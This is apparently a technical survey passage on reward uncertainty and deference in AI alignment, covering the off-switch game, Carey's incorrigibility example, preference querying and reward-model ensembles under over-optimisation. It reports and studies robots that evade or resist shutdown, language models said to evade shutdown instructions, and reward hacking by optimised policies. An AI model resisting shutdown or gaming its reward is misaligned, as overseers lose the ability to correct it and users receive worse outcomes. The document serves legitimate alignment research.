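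In Van Roy's version of the King Midas story, a genie grants the king's wish that everything he touches turn to gold, and the king loses his food, his water and his daughter. Van Roy argues that the wish was badly stated, but that the genie could also have considered that it might have misunderstood, and asked, "are you really sure? even food?" He thinks learning during use is especially necessary where nobody can gather enough data in advance, and adds that the field still needs algorithms that can do this at scale.

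### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this idea into a game with two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. Classical inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human acts as she would alone. The paper proves that this is not the best joint strategy, because the human can also teach and the robot can ask.

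Suppose a person arranges one bookshelf and a robot then arranges ten more. She wants the books ordered either by author or by subject, and the robot considers both equally likely. Arranging the nearest shelf is worth 3 points to her, but its books would end up in the same order either way, so the robot would still have to guess. Arranging another shelf is worth 2 points and shows which order she wants. Each shelf the robot arranges is worth 1 point if the order is right and nothing otherwise. If she arranges the nearest shelf, the expected total is 3 + 5 = 8. If she arranges the other, it is 2 + 10 = 12. As *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) puts it, she has an incentive to behave informatively because the robot then becomes more helpful.

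Real people may not be able to teach this well. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that they would have to think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, so they might find an ordinary demonstration easier.

The game is also hard to solve. It reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which part of the state is hidden, here the reward function. The original reduction includes every rule that assigns the human an action for each possible reward function. With 5 actions and 10 reward functions, there are nearly 10 million such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows the true reward. Its method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational.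 In its solutions to larger problems, the simulated human taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward for her because it interpreted her actions as teaching.

### The off-switch game

The best-known application of this framework concerns whether a robot would let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot three options. It can act at once, which is worth U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

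If the human always decides correctly, the robot's incentive to wait is the value of information above. For the action worth +10 or −10, this incentive is 5 points, or 4 if waiting loses 1 point. It shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot's belief about U is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, waiting gains 0.40 points when the mean is 0, 0.08 when it is 1 and 0.008 when it is 2. But the incentive is never negative, so this robot has no reason to disable the switch.

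This result requires the robot to treat the human's decision as evidence about U. If it treated a shutdown as a random event unrelated to U, waiting would never be better than both other options.

The result also changes if people make mistakes. Suppose the robot gives an action a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −10, so acting at once is worth 8. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 10%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer exactly when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is certain about U never gains by deferring to someone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always a fault. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the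 child an off switch.

A wrong estimate of e can remove the incentive too. If the person errs 2% of the time but the robot assumes 20%, it will act at once when it should wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain may not defer to a fallible human, while one that is too uncertain defers so much that it is of little use.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, the December 2025 paper that compared acting, doing nothing and deferring, extends the game to a robot that learns from a dataset of choices. In 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 noisy choices, then decided whether to defer. When it used only the most probable utility function, it never deferred. When it used any of three approximations to the posterior, it sometimes deferred, and all three led to similar decisions.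 The paper concludes that uncertainty is necessary for deferring to a fallible person, but it isn't sufficient, because the robot may still judge the person too unreliable.

### Preferences that people cannot rank

The same paper argues that standard preference data make people look less reliable than they are. Annotators usually have to choose one of two answers, even if they consider the two incomparable.

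Suppose a person values honesty and kindness. She gives them equal weight on average, but the weight on honesty varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 0.1. One answer is 3 points more honest than another and 2 points less kind, so it leads by 0.5 points on average. Under the paper's model, she would choose it 84% of the time. If it were 0.5 points better on both, she would choose it every time. A robot that assumed a single utility function would treat the other 16% of choices in the first case as mistakes, which would reduce its incentive to defer to her.

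The proposed remedy is to let people say that they can't rank two options, and to learn several utility functions instead of one. The robot then prefers one option to another only if it is better under the chosen rule for comparing vectors of utilities, such as a rule that requires higher utility under every function. With this change, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, even for a robot without uncertainty. This doesn't guarantee that deferring is best, and the theory leaves the robot undecided when the options remain incomparable.

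### Choosing which comparisons to request

Most of the evidence on asking comes from training, where each question is a comparison between two answers. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, with mixed results. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger benefit. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano model wrote 100 answers, and an algorithm picked two to compare. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro stood in for the human rater. The paper measured how often this simulated rater preferred the system's best-of-100 answer to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

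The best algorithm was *double Thompson sampling*. It picks one member at random from an ensemble of ten reward models and takes the answer that member scores highest. It then picks members again until one scores a different answer highest, so both answers have some chance of being the best. In the earlier table of five reward models, the method would compare A with B 53% of the time, and otherwise C with one of the others.

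Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 comparisons to match the performance that randomly drawn pairs reached with 30,000. It also did better than the best method that used a point estimate. Another algorithm, which requested comparisons where the ensemble's predictions varied most, did well at first and then fell behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept requesting comparisons of answers that were already likely to be poor, given the earlier comparisons.

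These results are favourable partly because the simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry model, so the system's assumption about how people choose was correct. The experiment also kept n at 100, so it didn't test whether better questions allow harder optimisation before quality falls.

Both the posterior and the rule for choosing questions matter. One common rule uses *information gain*, an estimate of how much a person's choice will reveal about the reward function, which leaves out unpredictability caused by label noise. A rule based only on how unpredictable the choice is might select two answers that every candidate reward function scores equally, so the person's choice would reveal nothing.

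In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each and synthetic answers. Of the three rules they tried for choosing questions, only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five. Their own method, which keeps a posterior over 200 combinations of the network's weights, predicted preferences as well as the others or better, and ran about five times faster than an ensemble. But policies trained on the different reward models performed similarly. None of the methods predicted choices well when the answers came from a crowd of real people with differing preferences.

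### Asking again after optimisation

Developers can also repeat the whole procedure, asking people to judge the optimised policy's answers before training the next reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts, labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of people. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. Nearly all configurations ran with eight random seeds.

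In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence if each round restarted from the original policy. This held when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 prompts, so fresh comparisons helped without a larger dataset. Keeping all the earlier comparisons worked even better.

Continuing from the previous round's policy was riskier, because policies that had already over-optimised often failed to recover. With this approach, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Even the best configuration improved little after three rounds and still over-optimised slightly. The experiment's gains came from asking about new behaviour, since it did not choose questions by uncertainty.

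*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that learns a correction to add to a human-written reward. The method trains a policy on the current reward, asks for comparisons between its behaviour and a reference policy's, updates the correction and repeats. In one of the paper's four simulated environments, the written reward is the average speed of traffic. The optimised policy uses self-driving cars to block a slip road so that other vehicles can't slow down the motorway. A person who compares this with ordinary driving will prefer the ordinary driving.

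That choice could mean that the reward is too low for ordinary driving or too high for blocking the road. The method favours the second explanation and leaves the reward unchanged where it already matches people's choices. Without these restrictions, the corrected reward overrated poor actions by the reference policy.

The experiments used simulated judges and three random seeds per environment. Policies trained on the repaired rewards matched or beat those from every rival method. After two updates, they were clearly ahead in three of the four environments and level with the best rival in the traffic environment. They also outperformed the reference policy in all four. In the glucose-monitoring environment, however, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the policy worse.

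This method keeps no posterior. Two of the rival methods chose comparisons where their reward models were most uncertain. One of these still needed more data than this method in three environments, even when it used the same rule for fitting corrections. So comparing an optimised policy with a trusted one can produce better questions than an uncertainty estimate does, at least when the written reward has a serious fault that the optimised policy exploits.

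### The cost in human time

In the 2017 experiments, a choice between short clips took up to five seconds. At five seconds each, 30,000 comparisons take about 42 hours and 3,000 take about 4. If each comparison means reading two long answers and takes a minute, those totals rise to 500 and 50 hours. Choosing questions well reduces this time, but people still have to judge the answers.

Van Roy describes ways for other AI systems to help. One system could choose between two behaviours and give a brief reason, so that a person only has to agree or disagree. Two systems could debate which behaviour is better. Both methods would save time, though the person's judgement would then depend partly on which points the systems mentioned.

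A penalty for asking also weakens the incentive to defer. In the model from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, a robot without uncertainty never defers once sending messages carries a penalty, even if the person is perfectly rational. The paper advises people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise a robot for asking. But if there is no penalty and the person is rational, an uncertain robot should ask about everything, however trivial. The paper notes that companies that charge for use profit from longer conversations. An assistant designed only to have its suggestions accepted might offer a small improvement when it knows of a large one.

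### When there is nothing left to ask

Suppose a system has asked every useful question and still gives an action a 30% chance of being worth −10 and a 70% chance of being worth +10. If the person doesn't know either, her pressing the off switch would give the system no more information than the lightning strike, so the system would act, because the action is worth 4 points on average.

Demski made this point in his exchange with Armstrong, saying that a system would at some stage optimise whatever mixture remained. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A system that defers only in order to learn has no reason to do so once it expects to learn nothing more. The off-switch game implies the same, because the system's incentive to wait falls to zero as its uncertainty does.

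One reply is that the system is then right to stop asking. If its posterior is accurate, the burden of further questions would outweigh their benefit, and a person with the same beliefs would agree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a person may know facts about the world that the robot lacks, so an off switch can be useful even if the robot knows that person's utility function exactly. Developers could also apply pessimism to the remaining mixture. But the first reply holds only if the posterior is accurate, and people most need an off switch when it is wrong.

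### Faults that answers cannot correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when the robot's reward function contains a mistake. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

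The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and learns from the human's orders. But it values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of cases where it is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50 points. That lowers the average by 2.5 points, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the robot expects to gain more by carrying on.

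Carey then makes obedience to the switch a fixed part of the program. The human can now order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. This earns 1 point from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the switch if it can, because it expects the human to occasionally give a random order. Giving it a large reward for shutting down would make working robots shut down as well. Giving it exactly what it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it.

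The theorems about deference don't cover these cases because they assume the robot's posterior is correct. Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the robot obeys for a fixed period and then tests whether its model predicted the human's orders. The check might expose the sign error, because the faulty robot expects the human to order the risky action almost every time. Carey objects that a system that can detect some faults will still resist correction when it has others. He prefers a guarantee that depends on one small verified module over one that depends on the whole prior and reward function.

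The last part of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* cites experiments in which models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes evaded a shutdown instruction to finish a task. A fixed bonus for obeying would not reliably prevent this. If evading shutdown could gain up to 10 points per task, a bonus of 11 would outweigh the gain from one task, but the gain from two could outweigh the bonus. The paper therefore gives the instruction *lexical priority*, which means the robot compares options first by whether they comply and considers the task only to break ties. It recommends building this rule in, because learning it from preference data would be difficult.

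A robot with this rule would comply even if it had no uncertainty left, which solves the problem of fully updated deference for shutdown. But it would comply because of the rule, not because it could learn anything from the person. The model also assumes the instruction has been issued, so it doesn't cover a robot that acts earlier to prevent one, which is how Carey's faulty robot got around the switch.

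## Whether reward uncertainty can be measured where it matters

Lowering doubtful rewards, weighting a penalty by variance and choosing questions by disagreement all need an estimate of how uncertain the reward is. The estimate helps against over-optimisation only if it is high for the answers that the reward model overrates. Those answers are often unlike the training data, so an estimate that works well on ordinary answers can still fail on them.

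### Ensembles and what their members share

The usual estimate of reward uncertainty is the spread of scores across an ensemble of reward models, which normally start as copies of one pretrained language model. They differ in the random starting weights of their final layers and sometimes in the comparisons they are trained on, but they share everything the original model learned from text.

Training many whole models takes a lot of compute. An ensemble of *output heads* takes less because its members share a single frozen language model. The model's *embedding* of an answer, a list of numbers from its last layer, is passed to several small networks that each return a score. The version in *RewardUQ* has 20 heads and a penalty that keeps each one near its own random starting weights, so that they don't become too similar. But the heads can differ only in how they score an embedding, so if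 a true answer and a false one have nearly the same embedding, every head gives them nearly the same score.

*Low-rank adapters* are a compromise that keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 16, this reduces the number of trained values from 16.8 million to about 131,000. Each ensemble member has its own adapters, so members can differ in how they represent an answer as well as in how they score it, although they all start from the same W.

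*Monte Carlo dropout* approximates an ensemble with one model. It switches off random parts of the embedding, usually many times, and measures how much the score varies.

### The Laplace approximation

Another way to get a posterior from a single trained model is to measure how quickly its fit to the data worsens as its weights move away from their best values. If the fit worsens quickly in some direction, the data determine the weights well in that direction. The *Laplace approximation* turns this curvature into a normal distribution over the weights. For a reward that is a weighted sum of the entries in the embedding z, RewardUQ computes the standard deviation of the reward as

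u(x, y) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z_w − z_l)(z_w − z_l)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over all comparisons, z_w and z_l are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ here is the strength of the prior. The full approximation also gives each comparison its own weight, but this version omits the weights to save computation.

In the example of the two presidents, suppose the embedding has just two entries, one for whether the answer is correct and one for whether it is long. With λ = 1 and 100 comparisons of a long correct answer with a short wrong one, the estimated reward gap between those two answers has a standard deviation of 0.10. The gap between a short correct answer and a long wrong one has a standard deviation of 1.41. The larger value reflects that correctness and length always occurred together in the comparisons, which a point estimate would not show.

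This measure of uncertainty can't detect a bias in the raters, because H is the same whichever answer they choose. Suppose the raters now make 100 comparisons between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. The standard deviation for that pair falls to 0.10 whether they always choose the correct answer or always choose the long one.

The formula also gives limited protection against extrapolation. If an answer's embedding moves twice as far from that of a reference answer in the same direction, its estimated advantage and the standard deviation both double. If the lower confidence bound on the advantage is positive for the nearer answer, it is therefore twice as large for the further one. When the data support somewhat longer answers, the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the benefit of length might stop.

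Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters. They treated the network as linear near its trained weights, so the variance of an answer's score is large if the score depends on adapter weights that the data barely constrain. They tested a reward model with 70 million parameters on 1,000 prompts, with 12,500 answers to each. The uncertainty penalty grew as best-of-n chose from more answers, which is direct evidence that the estimate can rise under optimisation. But in the linear case uncertainty grows along with estimated reward, whether or not the reward is right, so a rise on high-scoring answers does not by itself show that the estimate separates overrated answers from good ones.

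### Predicted variances

Some reward models return a mean and a variance for each answer. They treat the reward as a random draw from a normal distribution, and training adjusts both numbers to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Higher variance moves the predictions closer to 50%. If one answer's mean is 2 points higher than another's, its predicted chance of being chosen is 88% with no variance, but about 73% if the two variances add up to 8.

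Training therefore raises the variance where people choose less consistently than the means imply. If thousands of people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and other comparisons imply a gap of 2 between the mean rewards, the model can fit this with a variance of 8, even though more data would improve its estimates very little. For an unfamiliar kind of answer, there are no recorded choices to raise the variance, so the network extrapolates it from familiar answers. For these reasons, RewardUQ classes these variances as label noise and leaves such models out of its comparison.

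Developers can combine the two kinds of estimate. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a design by Lou and colleagues that uses an ensemble of models that predict variances. The variances represent noise, and disagreement between the models represents lack of knowledge.

### Conformal intervals

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to set the width of an interval around its next prediction. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict many quantiles of an answer's rating, which divide the scale into equally probable bands. They use the median as the reward. For each answer in a held-out calibration set, they check whether the narrowest band contains the actual rating, then the narrowest pair of neighbouring bands, then the narrowest three, and so on until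 the rating is covered.

Suppose the calibration set has 999 answers and the intervals should cover 90% of ratings. The method takes the 900th smallest of these numbers and uses that many bands for every new answer. If a new answer comes from the same source as the calibration answers, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so its interval contains its rating at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, although its intervals need to be wider. The widths reflect noise in the ratings as well as lack of knowledge.

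Pan and colleagues tested how well the reward model predicted the half of the ratings it was most certain about. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, it explained 54% of the variance in that half. An ensemble explained 40% in its own most certain half, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 36% in a random half. The test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers, so the experiment included no optimised answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the policy's answers could make the intervals unreliable.

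*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for that shift during training. An AI judge describes each answer using a small set of categories. A classifier then estimates how much more common each description is among the current policy's answers than among the original ones, and the method gives more weight to calibration answers whose descriptions have become more common. It repeats this at every training step. The intervals can also widen when there are too few calibration answers similar to the new one. With 100 calibration answers of weight 1 and a target of 90% coverage, a new answer of weight 20 would make up a sixth of the total weight, and its interval would cover the whole reward scale.

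The correction assumes that answers given the same description by the judge are right equally often before and after training. For example, if 90% of the answers the judge called well reasoned were right at the start, 90% of such answers must still be right later. A policy that learns to write answers that look well reasoned but are wrong would break this assumption, and the intervals would stay too narrow.

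### What RewardUQ measured

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, systematically compared four of these methods: output heads, low-rank adapters, dropout on a model trained with DPO, and the Laplace approximation for a linear final layer. It trained them on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. The underlying language models had 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some were general Qwen 3 models, and others were Skywork models already trained to predict rewards from about 26 million preference pairs.

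Each method gives an answer the interval r̂ ± k·u, where r̂ is the estimated reward, u is the method's uncertainty about that estimate, and k is a fixed multiplier. The method counts as confident about a comparison if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. For example, if the estimated rewards are 2 and 1, the method counts as confident if each interval extends 0.4 either way, but not if each extends 0.6.

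Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher reward. RewardUQ also measures two kinds of calibration error. For predictions, it groups comparisons by predicted probability and averages the difference between predicted probability and observed frequency. If a model gives a group of answers an 80% chance of winning and they win 72% of the time, that group's error is 0.08. For intervals, it counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside the predicted bounds. An interval wide enough to include every possible frequency would have no error, so this measure alone does not show whether the uncertainty is informative.

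The *ranking score* therefore rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident correct and confident wrong predictions. RewardUQ sets α to 0.2. At α = 0 the score depends only on how well confidence separates correct from wrong predictions, and a larger α gives more weight to accuracy.

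The next table applies the score to two imaginary models that are each right in 80 of 100 comparisons.

| Model | Right and confident | Right and unsure | Wrong and confident | Wrong and unsure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 40 | 40 | 4 | 16 | 0.37 |
| Never unsure | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |

The model that is always confident gets the higher score, although the other marked 16 of its 20 mistakes as uncertain. With α = 0, the scores would be 0.30 and 0. RewardUQ partly guards against this by rejecting training settings with large calibration errors before it applies the score. A developer who wants to catch overrated answers should still give confident mistakes more weight than this score does.

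The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three datasets. The size of the language model and its starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The ensemble of heads and the Laplace approximation gained most from starting with a Skywork reward model, because they can't improve the embeddings they receive. Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration errors for predictions were mostly below 0.10, and those for intervals mostly below 0.04.

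These results give developers a good reason to start from a model that already predicts rewards well. They don't show that the uncertainty rises under optimisation, because RewardUQ tested the estimates separately from policy training. Starting every ensemble member from the same model could make the uncertainty less likely to rise, since all the members inherit any errors in the 26 million preference pairs used to train that model.

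### Good calibration with poor knowledge of errors

Good calibration can be misleading. In an earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer. The average prediction was well calibrated. But when they used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the reward model trained on them was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

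To find out why, they trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 for ensembles of three models and peaked at 0.36 for ensembles of 42. So disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error.

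The two findings are compatible because calibration concerns total uncertainty. An ensemble can correctly predict that people will choose one kind of summary 70% of the time without showing which of its predictions are based on too little data. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets the members learn from few comparisons but limits how much they can disagree. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several models separately.

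The failure to choose useful comparisons may be partly due to selecting from existing pairs of summaries. The experiment on Gemini Nano, where an ensemble reduced the number of comparisons needed tenfold, could instead pair any two of 100 new answers.

### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suggestion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which controlled the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, acting as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with their source.

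On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. Among the largest models for Reddit summaries, average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more in how they scored answers that one of them had selected. For the largest models, the table shows the average reward given to the best of n summaries by the model that chose them and by others of the same size.

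| n | Model that chose | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

Reward models disagree more where they are less reliable, and they disagree about twice as much when their pretraining differs. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models with the same pretraining. Reinforcement learning also made the models' rankings diverge, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

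But the disagreement gives no special warning as selection becomes stronger. Scores from models with different pretraining rise by about 76% as much as the chosen score at both n = 2 and n = 64. This is the pattern that ordinary selection of lucky errors would produce, and it does not show where the true reward begins to fall.

Eisenstein and colleagues next combined the models into ensembles of five. They used a larger reward model with the same kind of training to judge how often the selected answers beat those of the original policy. The results below are for the largest ensembles, with n = 64 for Reddit summaries and n = 32 for the assistant.

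| Rule | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

A single reward model achieved 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on the assistant task. Every ensemble did better, and varying the pretraining between members helped under every rule for combining their scores. The rules that penalise disagreement beat the mean only slightly, and only in some of the summary tests with the two smaller model sizes. With the smallest models and different pretraining, for example, the mean won 72.1% of comparisons and the mean minus the standard deviation won 73.1%. These rules should have done better if disagreement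 reliably marked overrated answers, so most of the benefit came from averaging out individual models' errors and little from identifying where they occurred.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did. With the smallest reward models on the assistant task, halving β from 0.05 to 0.025 reduced the judged reward from 1.03 to −0.35 for a single model, from 1.50 to 0.04 for the mean of five models with the same pretraining, and from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean of five with different pretraining. Varying the pretraining made the fall much smaller but did not prevent it. A judge based on PaLM 2, which had not been trained on these preference data, found more over-optimisation than the usual judge, a reward model that had. The usual judge evidently had some of the same errors as the reward models it was evaluating.

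### Faults that every member shared

After reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the policies' answers had changed dramatically. They found five that the ensembles with different pretraining did not prevent:

- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists.
- Reddit summaries became about twice as long.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the original post.
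- News summaries became very short.
- News summaries left out most of the numbers.

The last two came from training for factual accuracy, since a summary that says little can contradict little.

These faults have different origins. People slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and optimisation exaggerated that preference. They showed no such preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The comparisons therefore left the value of lists largely undetermined, so the ensemble members ought to have disagreed about it. Instead, they scored lists similarly, despite their different pretraining seeds.

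Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. Members tend to disagree about close comparisons, where a small change in the fit reverses the prediction. Optimisation moves answers away from these cases and into regions where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction. Dropout and other methods that don't track distance from the training data may fail in the same way.

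### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

No refinement of disagreement can solve this completely. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all the members share and an independent part of its own, u_j. For J members of equal quality,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u_j)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u_j)

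The shared part appears only in the first formula and dominates it when J is large. Suppose five members each have an error variance of 1.25. If 1 unit of that variance is shared, their expected disagreement is 0.2 and the mean's error variance is 1.05. If none of it is shared, their expected disagreement is 1 and the mean's error variance is 0.25, so the ensemble with less disagreement is much less accurate.

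Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores from inside the ensemble can never identify the shared part. Suppose all members rate flattering answers 3 points too high. They would give the same scores if flattering answers really were worth 3 points more. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

This limits the guarantees for ensembles too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if n reward models share no bias, averaging them leaves the policy's true reward below the best attainable level by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But it warns that models fine-tuned from the same base often make correlated errors, which averaging does not remove.

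### Larger models and different families

Results from 2026 cast doubt on how much diversity is gained by using models from different developers instead of just changing the random seed, though these results concern AI judges more than conventional reward models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, which used judges from three model families, a panel of four carried about as much independent information as 1.5 judges.

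*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the average score of four evaluators as the reward. The evaluators came from different model families and had between 3 and about 12 billion parameters. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score kept rising. The experiment does not show that all four evaluators scored wrong answers too highly, because a large error by one or two could have raised the average.

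The largest test so far comes from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They compared 15 models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, as judges of factual claims. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that two models both accept. If the models wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, this share is

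p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both error rates are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that the correlation fell from 0.36 within model families to 0.26 between them. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. More accurate judges would have helped more than judges from different families.

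They also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. With labelled examples from the same dataset, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets this fell to between 64% and 66%. Shared errors thus leave some trace inside the models, but a detector needs outside labels to learn it and loses much of its accuracy when the claims change, and optimisation would change them further.

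### What a good test would measure

A convincing test would use answers produced by optimisation at several strengths, up to and beyond the point where the true reward starts to fall. At each strength, it would compare an answer's uncertainty with how much the reward model overrates it. Among answers with equally high scores, the overrated ones should have higher uncertainty. A rise in average uncertainty is not enough, since uncertainty may rise on good and bad answers alike. The estimate should also identify overrated answers better than simple warning signs do, such as an answer's length or its distance from the reference policy.

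The judge must not share the reward model's errors. A proof checker or a set of program tests works well where one exists, and other tasks need careful human judgement. Afrin and Shihab recommend two independent sources of judgement, because random error in a single judge looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. In their own attempt, 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems gave a guarantee too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

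Researchers could also plant known faults in the preference data. In one version, long answers would always be correct, so the data would not show whether length itself matters. A good uncertainty estimate should then be high for long wrong answers. In another version, raters would consistently prefer long answers even when they were wrong. The estimated uncertainty should then fall as the data accumulate, because the data show clearly what the raters prefer, even though they are biased.

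## What experiments show about averaging and pessimism

An imperfect uncertainty estimate is still useful if lowering rewards according to it leads to better answers. Researchers can test this by optimising the same policy against different versions of the reward and comparing the true rewards that result. To measure what pessimism adds, they must compare the pessimistic ensemble with the plain average of the same models, which few experiments have done. If they compare it only with a single reward model, any improvement could also come from averaging out the members' individual mistakes.

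### Five reward models and a gold model

Coste and colleagues made the first such comparison for language models in 2023. As in Gao's experiments, a larger gold reward model stood in for people. It had 7 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model's scores determined which was labelled better. In one version of the dataset, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of these labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

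Reversed labels make the reward harder to learn. Even when one answer is clearly better, the labels favour it only 75% of the time, which implies a reward gap of about 1.1 points under the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model that fitted the noisy labels correctly would never produce a larger gap, so a small error in its scores could more easily change which answer ranks first.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the order of the training data. Most tests used models with 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion. They then optimised the policy separately against a single model's score, the mean of the five scores, the lowest score (WCO), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (UWO).

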